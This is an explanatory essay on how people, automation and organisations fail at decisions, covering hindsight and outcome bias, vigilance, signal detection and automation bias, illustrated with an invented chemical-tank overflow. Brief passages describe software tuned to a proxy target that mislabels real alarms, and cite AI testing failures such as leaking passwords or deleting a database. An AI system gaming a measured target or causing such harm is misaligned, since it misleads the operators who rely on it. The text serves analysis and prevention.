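# How people, machines and organisations fail at decisions, and how to tell which failure occurred

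## What counts as a decision failure, and what does it mean to diagnose one?

A decision failure is a choice, or a failure to choose, that was poor given the information available at the time. Studying these failures draws on psychology, engineering, computer science and the sociology of organisations, because the decision-maker may be a person, a machine or an organisation. Four kinds of failure come up repeatedly in accidents. People miss things they should notice. People accept wrong output from automation. Machines pursue a measured target instead of the one their designers intended. Organisations receive warnings and do not act on them. An accident investigator has to work out which of these happened, and sometimes more than one did.

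### Bad decisions and bad luck

A bad outcome alone does not show that anyone decided badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told subjects about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition causes him chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with the operation, and the man dies.

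Suppose the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the surgery. The operation then offers 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years of life, compared with 10 years in pain without it. A physician who chooses it for a hundred such patients should expect to lose about eight of them. Those deaths are bad luck, because the physician used the same reasoning for the patients who survived. But a physician who never looked up the death rate decided badly even if the patient recovers.

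Some decision failures cannot be assigned to a person, a machine or an organisation alone. Over-reliance, for example, means following an automated system when one's own judgement or other available evidence would have served better, so it takes both a person and a machine. A wrong output that nobody follows is a software fault but not over-reliance, and a person who follows a correct output comes to no harm, however little they checked. An investigator who examines only the operator or only the software will therefore miss over-reliance.

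### Modes, active failures and latent conditions

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a decision-maker goes wrong, not a single bad outcome. The idea is useful only if failures recur. Reason (2000) argues in *Human error* that mishaps fall into patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is on duty.

A workable rule is that two incidents belong to different failure modes if a measure that prevents one would not prevent the other. This rule adapts a suggestion from Li, Hays and colleagues (2026). *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* studies how long a developer should test an AI system before releasing it. The developer adds fixes as failures turn up, and under one of the paper's definitions, a failure is new if the existing fixes would not address it. For example, a filter that stops an AI system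 from leaking passwords would not stop it from deleting a database, so these are two modes.

The rule makes failure modes depend on the fixes one has in mind. Requiring a second person to check every alarm might catch both an alarm the operator overlooked and one the operator wrongly dismissed, while a louder tone would help only with the overlooked one. Other definitions are possible. In their own experiment, Li and colleagues used a fixed list of 538 categories, produced by clustering a language model's descriptions of the failures it found in recorded sessions of AI coding assistants. A coarser clustering would have produced fewer categories. There is no correct number of failure modes, and the four kinds compared here are a coarse grouping that is justified if they call for different remedies.

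Causes also differ in their distance from the harm. An active failure is an error made close to the harm in time and place. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing or rules that exists before the harm and makes an active failure more likely or worse. Reason's example of active failure is Chernobyl, where operators violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. He says some latent conditions, such as understaffing and fatigue, provoke errors in the workplace, while others, such as untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures, leave lasting holes in the defences. He compares the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

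Reason adds that the decisions that create latent conditions are not always mistaken. A manager can staff a night shift sensibly on the evidence available and still create a weakness. People can find and remedy latent conditions before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues set out the theory in four levels, with unsafe acts at the bottom and preconditions, supervision and organisational influences above them. Active failures belong only to the bottom level.

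This distinction is independent of the four kinds of failure. If developers tuned software to a poor target years ago, that software is a latent condition for tonight's operator, even though it is also making an error tonight.

### Diagnosis as a choice between rival causes

Diagnosis means using evidence to decide which of several possible causes produced a failure. Evidence helps only if the rival causes predict it to different degrees. For two causes A and B and a piece of evidence E, the odds form of Bayes' rule makes this exact:

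odds of A over B after seeing E = odds before × (probability of E if A is true ÷ probability of E if B is true)

When the ratio in brackets is 1, E leaves the question where it was, however striking E may be.

In an invented case, a high-level alarm appears on a control-room screen at a chemical storage site at 03:10. Monitoring software has tagged it "probable sensor fault", but the sensor is working. The one operator on shift takes no action, and at 03:50 the tank overflows. All four explanations below predict an alarm, an inactive operator and a spill, so those facts are not enough to tell the explanations apart.

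If the operator never noticed the alarm, the system log should contain no click on it, and the operator should not remember it. Other operators watching the same screen at the same hour for an equally rare event should miss a similar share of alarms, and removing the software's tag should make little difference to that share.

If the cause was over-reliance, the operator saw the alarm. The log should show a click that opened it, another that dismissed it a few seconds later, and no visit to the graph of the tank's level, which was available and showed the level rising. The tag would have strongly influenced the operator, so many more operators should check the graph if they see the same alarm without the tag.

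The software may have been tuned for the wrong target. Suppose its developers tuned it to reduce the number of alarms that operators later marked as a nuisance, and tagging alarms as sensor faults was an easy way to do that. Engineers who replay the night's sensor readings with no operator present should then see the same wrong tag. The site's records should also show that, after the tuning, nuisance complaints fell and the software tagged a larger share of real overfills as sensor faults. A random software error could also explain the wrong tag, but it would not lead us to expect those changes in the records.

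If an organisation failed to act on a warning, records outside the control room should show that someone reported, before the spill, that the tags were unreliable or that one operator could not watch the whole site. They should also show that the report reached a manager with the authority to change something, and that nothing changed. If nobody sent such a report, the site may still have been badly run, but its managers did not fail to act on that warning.

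Several of these predictions depend on a diagnostic probe, a deliberate change to one factor to see whether the failure persists. A miss and over-reliance cannot both explain the same few minutes, because the operator either registered the alarm or did not. The software's target and the managers' inaction came earlier, and each is compatible with either account of the operator. An investigator who finds a damning memo about either has therefore learned little about whether the operator registered the alarm at 03:10. Formal methods such as HFACS and CAST organise this kind of inquiry, but investigators using any method have to separate the question of what the operator did from questions about these earlier factors.

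### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

The investigator knows that the tank overflowed, which the operator did not know. This knowledge leads to two well-studied errors, and both bias judgement in a consistent direction.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was, once it is known. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned them to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of these four received a false report. He ran the design six times, using four events,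 which gave 24 comparisons.

In all 24 cases, students who had read the reported outcome rated it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. One group that was told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while students told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the group told no outcome.

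The report also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated the relevance of that sentence at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, and at 4.11 if they believed the Gurkas had. For an investigator, this may be worse than the shift in probabilities, because someone who knows about the overflow will pick out different lines in the log from someone who doesn't.

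The students may have been reasoning sensibly, because learning how one war ended is information about how such wars tend to go. Fischhoff granted this and ran two further experiments that largely rule it out as an explanation. In one, 80 students received an outcome but had to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than before. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the outcome. Those given an outcome overshot by 8.7 points, even though it could not have informed the people whose answers they were guessing. This last task is close to what an accident investigator does.

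Later evidence mostly supports the effect, though its size in this design is unsettled. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Direct replications of the 1975 work are few. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and a mean effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. The other failure has a very similar title and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may well rest on the same data. It seems safe to expect hindsight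 bias in an investigation, but not to assume that it will amount to ten points.

Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out even when they already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey isolated it by telling raters the probabilities, as in the bypass case, so the outcome gave them no further relevant information. Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with matched cases that differed only in the result. The physician's decision to operate scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had also shown the bias.

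Four more experiments found the same thing, including one with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could suspect hidden information. In the last experiment, students read about a classmate who chose twice between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and a deck of unknown make-up. Each red card would win them both $20. The classmate tried the unknown deck first, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, and makes less sense after a red one. The classmate won both times in one version of the story and lost both times in the other, so the loser had decided better. Of the 29 students who read about the loser, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose for them and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

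This finding has replicated well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Part of the increase may come from a difference in design. Each of the original students saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In the replication, different people judged the two versions. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed an effect of 0.64.

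Outcomes are still useful as evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that when an investigator does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first hint of a bad decision. The hint should count for less as the investigator learns what the decision-maker knew. Once the investigator has established from the log what was on the operator's screen at 03:10, the spill adds no further evidence about whether dismissing the alarm was reasonable. It would help to know how many similar alarms, with the same tag, turned out to be real sensor faults, but an inquiry limited to the night of the accident will not have that number.

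Warning investigators about hindsight is unlikely to be enough. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might help. In the invented case, investigators could give experienced operators fifty alarms from the same month, including the fatal one, unmarked, and ask which they would have checked.

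## Why do people miss what they are watching for?

If the storage-site operator never opened the 03:10 alarm, the log has no record of a click on it, and several different errors could explain that. A common classification sorts errors by whether the plan or its execution went wrong. In a slip, the operator means to open the alarm but clicks on the one below it. In a lapse, the operator means to open it after a phone call but forgets. In a mistake, the operator carries out a poor plan, such as leaving the alarm alone in the belief that high-level alarms at night are harmless. In all three cases the operator knows about the alarm, whereas someone who misses an alarm either never registers it or takes it for part of the normal display.

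Experimenters have made people miss things by having them watch for a long time, making the targets rare, or showing them something they were not looking for.

### Long watches, rare targets and unexpected objects

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British air force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radars, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his clock test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer on a clock-like device and had to report when it occasionally moved two steps instead of one. They detected fewer of these double steps as the session went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour.

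Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and other laboratories soon found it too. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) redraws three early curves, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fall from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, they fall from around 70% to a little above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target, even when each search is short. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping photographs. When the share of displays that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

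Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. The trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when the researchers made cancer common among the images. The images of those cancers were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, although the two settings may have differed in other ways, such as time pressure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even larger difference among people playing a game that involved looking for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

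Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something because attention is on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) as perhaps the best-known study of it in radiology. Radiologists scrolled through five sets of CT images looking for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. Most of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although it was much larger than a nodule and eye tracking showed that many of them had looked straight at it.

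This miss does not show that the radiologists were bad at their job, which was to find nodules. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They think this reflects the analysts' expertise, since experts filter out what is irrelevant to the match. Other radiology experiments are a better guide to clinical risk because they used unexpected objects that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. An investigator of such a miss has to ask whether anyone had told the person to watch for what they missed.

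### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A falling detection rate can mean that the watcher has become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or that the watcher now requires more evidence before reporting a signal. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes.

Suppose an inspector on a production line looks at each item and gets an impression of how defective it seems. Sound items vary in the impression they make, and so do defective ones, so there are two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory assumes to be equally wide. The inspector rejects every item whose impression is stronger than some cut-off. A hit is a rejected defective item, and a false alarm is a rejected sound one. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is how far the cut-off lies from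 the midpoint between the curves, with positive values for a stricter inspector. Both can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28.

An inspector starts a shift by catching 90% of the defective items and wrongly rejecting 10% of the sound ones. Late in the shift, the inspector catches only 70% of the defective items. How to interpret this drop depends on the share of sound items the inspector is now rejecting.

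| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Late, if false alarms fell too | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Late, if false alarms did not change | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

If false alarms fell to 2%, the inspector can tell sound items from defective ones as well as before but has become more reluctant to reject items. If false alarms stayed at 10%, the inspector has lost sensitivity. The value of c rises in this case too, which is easy to misread as greater reluctance, but the cut-off is still 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound item. The value rises because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moved when the curve for defective items moved closer to the curve for sound ones.

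The remedies differ because an inspector can choose to change their criterion. An inspector who has become too reluctant to reject items can return to 90% hits and 10% false alarms by rejecting doubtful ones again, and a manager can encourage this by penalising misses more heavily or sending doubtful items to a second check. If the inspector's sensitivity has instead fallen to a d′ of 1.81, getting back to 90% hits this way would mean rejecting 30% of the sound items. That inspector needs a slower line, better lighting or a reference item to compare against.

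A strict criterion may even be sensible. Suppose 1% of items are defective, and the inspector wants to make as few errors as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. With the original d′ of 2.56, the best c is ln(99) ÷ 2.56, or about 1.79. In 10,000 items, this inspector would miss about 70 of the 100 defects and wrongly reject about 10 sound items, making about 80 errors in total. With c at 0 the total would be about 1,000, nearly all of them false alarms. A person who adjusts to rarity in this way may therefore be right about how to minimise errors, yet miss most of the targets. The mistake is treating the two errors as equal, since a missed weapon or tumour does far more harm than a second look.

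### Did sensitivity fall, or did attention lapse?

Researchers began applying this theory to long watches in the early 1960s and reached different conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that their observers' criterion had become stricter and that d′ had not changed. J. Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that d′ fell.

In 1979 Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only in fast tasks that load memory, which would reconcile such results. In one of his experiments, some listeners heard a series of tones and had to report any that was slightly louder, by comparing each tone with a remembered standard. Others heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone, so they didn't need to remember anything. The sounds came at 15 or 30 a minute. Hits and false alarms declined over time in all four conditions, but d′ fell only for the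 louder-tone task at the fast rate. But when See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies in 1995, they found losses of sensitivity in the great majority, including many slow tasks and many that did not load memory.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many of these losses might not be real. The measures depend on counting false alarms, and most vigilance tasks produce hardly any. Suppose the inspector sees 100 sound items in the first half hour and 100 in the last, and wrongly rejects none of them. Because z(0) is minus infinity, the analyst substitutes a small false-alarm rate, such as 0.5%, for both periods. If hits fall from 90% to 70%, d′ appears to drop from 3.86 to 3.10. But the inspector may only have become more reluctant to reject items, with a true false-alarm rate that fell from 0.4% to 0.03%, a change too small to detect with 100 sound items in each period.

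They supported this with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. The other group also saw the names of creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and were tempting enough to produce false alarms. When they analysed every response, sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups. When they compared only the targets with the tempting words, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained.

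Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignores large parts of the literature. They accept, though, that very rare false alarms can produce a spurious loss of sensitivity. The argument seems right about many modern tasks, which are short and easy. It is weaker against older experiments like Parasuraman's, in which listeners rated their confidence after every sound, giving him much more data than a handful of false alarms.

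A third possible cause is a momentary lapse of attention, during which the person does not judge the item at all. (These lapses are different from the lapses of memory described earlier.) Suppose the inspector's sensitivity and criterion never change, but late in the shift their attention lapses for two items in every nine, and those items pass unexamined. Hits fall from 90% to 70% and false alarms from 10% to 7.8%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.94 and a c of 0.45, as if the inspector had become both less sensitive and stricter.

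Testing inspectors with obvious defects can separate these explanations. An attentive inspector will catch a cracked casing even with a strict criterion or somewhat reduced sensitivity, but one whose attention has lapsed is as likely to miss it as a hairline scratch. Researchers therefore vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its maximum.

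McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared such curves from the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found evidence for all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to a large existing dataset. An earlier analysis of that dataset had found a loss of sensitivity, but theirs pointed to lapses instead.

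McCarley has since reported a result that goes against his earlier one. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) asked 356 people to report when two small marks were unusually far apart. The marks appeared in moving visual noise 40 times a minute, conditions the researchers chose to encourage a loss of sensitivity. People's criterion became stricter and they lapsed more often, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

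Another 2026 experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, did find a large fall in d′ over 18 minutes. But it calculated d′ from hits and false alarms, and lapses would lower that figure, as they did for the inspector. The two results may therefore not conflict. A stricter criterion and more frequent lapses are now the better-supported explanations for misses during a long watch. A real loss of sensitivity is still possible in some tasks, but a fall in d′ alone is weak evidence for it.

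### Overload or boredom

Researchers also disagree about why this happens. According to overload theories, watching is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Opponents of these theories argue that watching is dull, so people's minds wander or they decide the task is no longer worth the effort.

The overload theory explains why sensitivity seemed to fall most in fast tasks that load memory. If the 2026 result holds up, the theory loses some of its best evidence, because people forced to make 40 judgements a minute should have been among the most likely to run short of resources.

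Some of the oldest findings are also hard to explain with the depletion theory. Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance, could reduce or remove the decline. A half-hour break had the same effect, as both theories would predict, but a phone call provides little rest. In the 2026 feedback experiment, the standardised fall in d′ was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. Feedback gives people more to process, and it's hard to see how that would restore a depleted resource. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe further experiments in which greater motivation or interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance.

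Boredom does not explain everything either. Mackworth also found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so the decline is not simply due to unwillingness. Jumping spiders also respond less over time, in a pattern strikingly similar to the human one, and caffeine reduces their decline. This suggests that something more basic than daydreaming is involved. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every case. The current evidence favours disengagement over exhaustion, which gives managers a reason to try interruptions and feedback before concluding that staff need to make more effort.

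People who supervise a machine that rarely fails have to watch for a long time for a rare event. The safety driver of the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had this task. Such supervision can also lead people to rely too much on the machine.

### Testing for the cause of a miss

An investigator can rarely measure d′ for the night of an accident, because there was only one signal. The investigator can instead run diagnostic probes on comparable people under comparable conditions.

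One such probe is a time-on-task curve, which plots hits and false alarms against time since the start of the watch. If the storage site's operators catch most test alarms at the start of a shift but few five hours in, a decline over the watch becomes a plausible explanation for what happened at 03:10. On a night shift, the hour also gets later as time on watch increases, so the comparison should include operators who started at different hours. It should also include false alarms, because detection rate alone cannot distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*).

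Investigators can test for the low-prevalence effect by changing how often targets appear. If operators miss an alarm when it is rare but catch it when it is common, they are able to see it, and the problem is in how they search or decide. Some of these misses may be slips, since observers in low-prevalence experiments sometimes press "absent" too quickly and can fix the error if allowed to correct their last response.

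People may also miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with the target present in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on accuracy. However, this finding relies on people's own reports, and the researchers did not control when minds wandered. Mind wandering also cannot easily explain why people give up a search early, because people took longer to decide that a target was absent when their minds were wandering, whereas rarity made those decisions faster.

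Eye tracking helps show where a search went wrong. Dewis and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people missed rare targets mostly because they never looked directly at them. When they did look at a rare target, they were more likely to dismiss it than if it had been common.

Planted targets test how well people search and may help them search better. Airport screening in many countries uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Managers can use the results to keep a running estimate of each screener's hit rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 displays.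 Adding 50 displays with feedback raised the hit rate on the original 250. For some students, the extra displays were scattered throughout and all contained a T. For the others, they came in a single run halfway through and half contained a T. The two arrangements worked about equally well.

False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, which the researchers took to mean that sensitivity had improved and the criterion had not changed. But the objection from Thomson and colleagues applies here too, because false alarms were so rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which would fit a looser criterion. Becker's group has better evidence from eye tracking in a later experiment. The planted targets drew people's eyes towards items that shared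 features with the frequent targets, but did not make people inspect more items or change how readily they accepted one as a target.

When the students had to search for both a T and an O, the benefit of planted targets for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted that letter. So a site that tests its operators only with pump alarms may learn little about how well they notice a high-level alarm, and may not make them better at noticing one.

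Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them in real time which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Eye tracking is also limited as a diagnostic tool. A recording of the operator's gaze at 03:10 could show that their eyes never reached the alarm. But if their eyes did reach it, the recording would not show whether they noticed it, since many of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked right at it.

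## Why do people accept wrong answers from automated systems?

Suppose instead that the storage-site operator did open the 03:10 alarm, but accepted the software's wrong tag without checking the graph. Psychologists call this a commission error, which means following wrong advice from an automated system without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. The operator would have made an omission error if the software had hidden the alarm instead of tagging it, and the operator had therefore done nothing even though the graph still showed the tank filling.

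Researchers also distinguish complacency, a failure of monitoring, from automation bias, a failure of deciding. A complacent operator looks at the raw readings too rarely because the automation usually takes care of them. Automation bias leads an operator to give the system's output too much weight or to use it instead of working out an answer. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They report that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention.

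### When the aid is silent or wrong

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared the errors people made in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid was silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

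Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overestimating it is unlikely to explain their errors. They guessed on average that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation does not show which came first.

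Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, excessive trust, and so leads managers to favour training or new procedures when several mechanisms may be at work. Skitka's next experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs with a similar aid, supports the objection. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding "Verify" to each instruction or telling students that they must verify every one. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but did not reduce omission errors. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas nothing prompts a check when the aid gives no instruction.

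### A higher score with severe over-reliance

Skitka reports that in the first experiment, the students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. The aided students scored 11.18 higher on the 88 events where the aid worked, 2.26 lower on the six where it was silent, and 3.92 lower on the six where it gave wrong instructions. The last figure is based on the unaided students receiving full credit for those six events, which the totals imply.

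The abstract of the 1999 paper nevertheless says that the unaided participants "out-performed" the others, but the NASA figures support this only for the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. Accident records can mislead in the same way, because they include the times someone followed an aid that was wrong, but not the many times an aid prevented an error.

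A simplified example shows how large the two effects can be. An aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. A person working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the aid would have been right. With the aid, the person's accuracy rises to 98% in the cases where the aid is right and falls to 30% in those where it is wrong.

| Correct answers | Aid right (90 cases) | Aid wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
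|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Aid alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Person with aid | 88.2 | 3 | 91.2 |

The person with the aid gets more answers right than either the person or the aid alone. In the ten cases where the aid is wrong, the person gets three right instead of eight, but this loss of five is smaller than the gain of 16.2 correct answers in the other cases.

The aid does more harm than good if errors in the last ten cases are more than about 3.2 times as harmful as errors in the other ninety, or if its reliability drops below about 74% and the person keeps using it in the same way.

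### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read mammograms with suggested classifications, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. But in a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

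Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, which might make a wrong answer harder to reject. Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians respond to such advice in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians diagnosed written cases with a language model's recommendations in front of them. One randomly chosen group received only correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in some cases. The second group's diagnoses were less accurate, even though the physicians had training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

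Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. In the simplified example, a person would be right 98% of the time with right advice and 30% with wrong advice, a gap of 68 percentage points. Only 50 of those points are harm from wrong advice, because the person would have been right 80% of the time alone. The other 18 are the benefit of right advice. The studies are therefore good evidence that advice influences doctors, but they do not show how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

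### Measuring appropriate reliance

An unaided control group solves that problem. At the storage site, this would be the operators who see the alarms without the software's tags.

Investigators can plant wrong advice to get enough failures to study, but they have to decide how often to do it. If half of the advice is wrong, operators will soon learn to distrust it, and the test will underestimate how much they usually rely on it. If only 1% is wrong, which might be realistic, investigators need 10,000 judgements to observe 100 responses to wrong advice.

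To tell whether advice changed a particular person's answer, investigators need to record that person's own judgement before showing the advice, because a comparison between groups cannot show individual changes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures that Schemmer and colleagues based on such records. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the aid's answer when they were wrong at first and the aid is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the aid is wrong.

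Suppose every case in the simplified example has two possible answers, and the person never changes an answer that agrees with the aid's. The person starts with the wrong answer in 18 of the cases where the aid is right, and switches in 16.2 of them, so relative AI reliance is 90%. The person starts with the right answer in eight of the cases where the aid is wrong, and keeps it in three of them, so relative self-reliance is 37.5%. Without a record of the person's first answers, an investigator would see the person agree with seven wrong answers and might blame the aid for all of them, even though the person had already made the same mistake in two.

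Asking people for a first judgement might make them more committed to it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's and people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the best attainable scores differed between the two conditions, which makes the results harder to compare.

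Guo and colleagues also object to defining appropriate reliance as accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so even someone who uses all the available information perfectly will sometimes accept a wrong one. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the aid's answer when it differs from their own. A person over-relies if that level is higher than a rational decision-maker's would be with the same information.

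They then divide the person's lost score into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The calculation uses four scores:

- R is the best attainable score for someone choosing between their own answer and the aid's.
- R₀ is the score from always using the better of the two.
- Rₘ is the best attainable score for someone who follows the aid as often as the real person does.
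- B is the real person's score.

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

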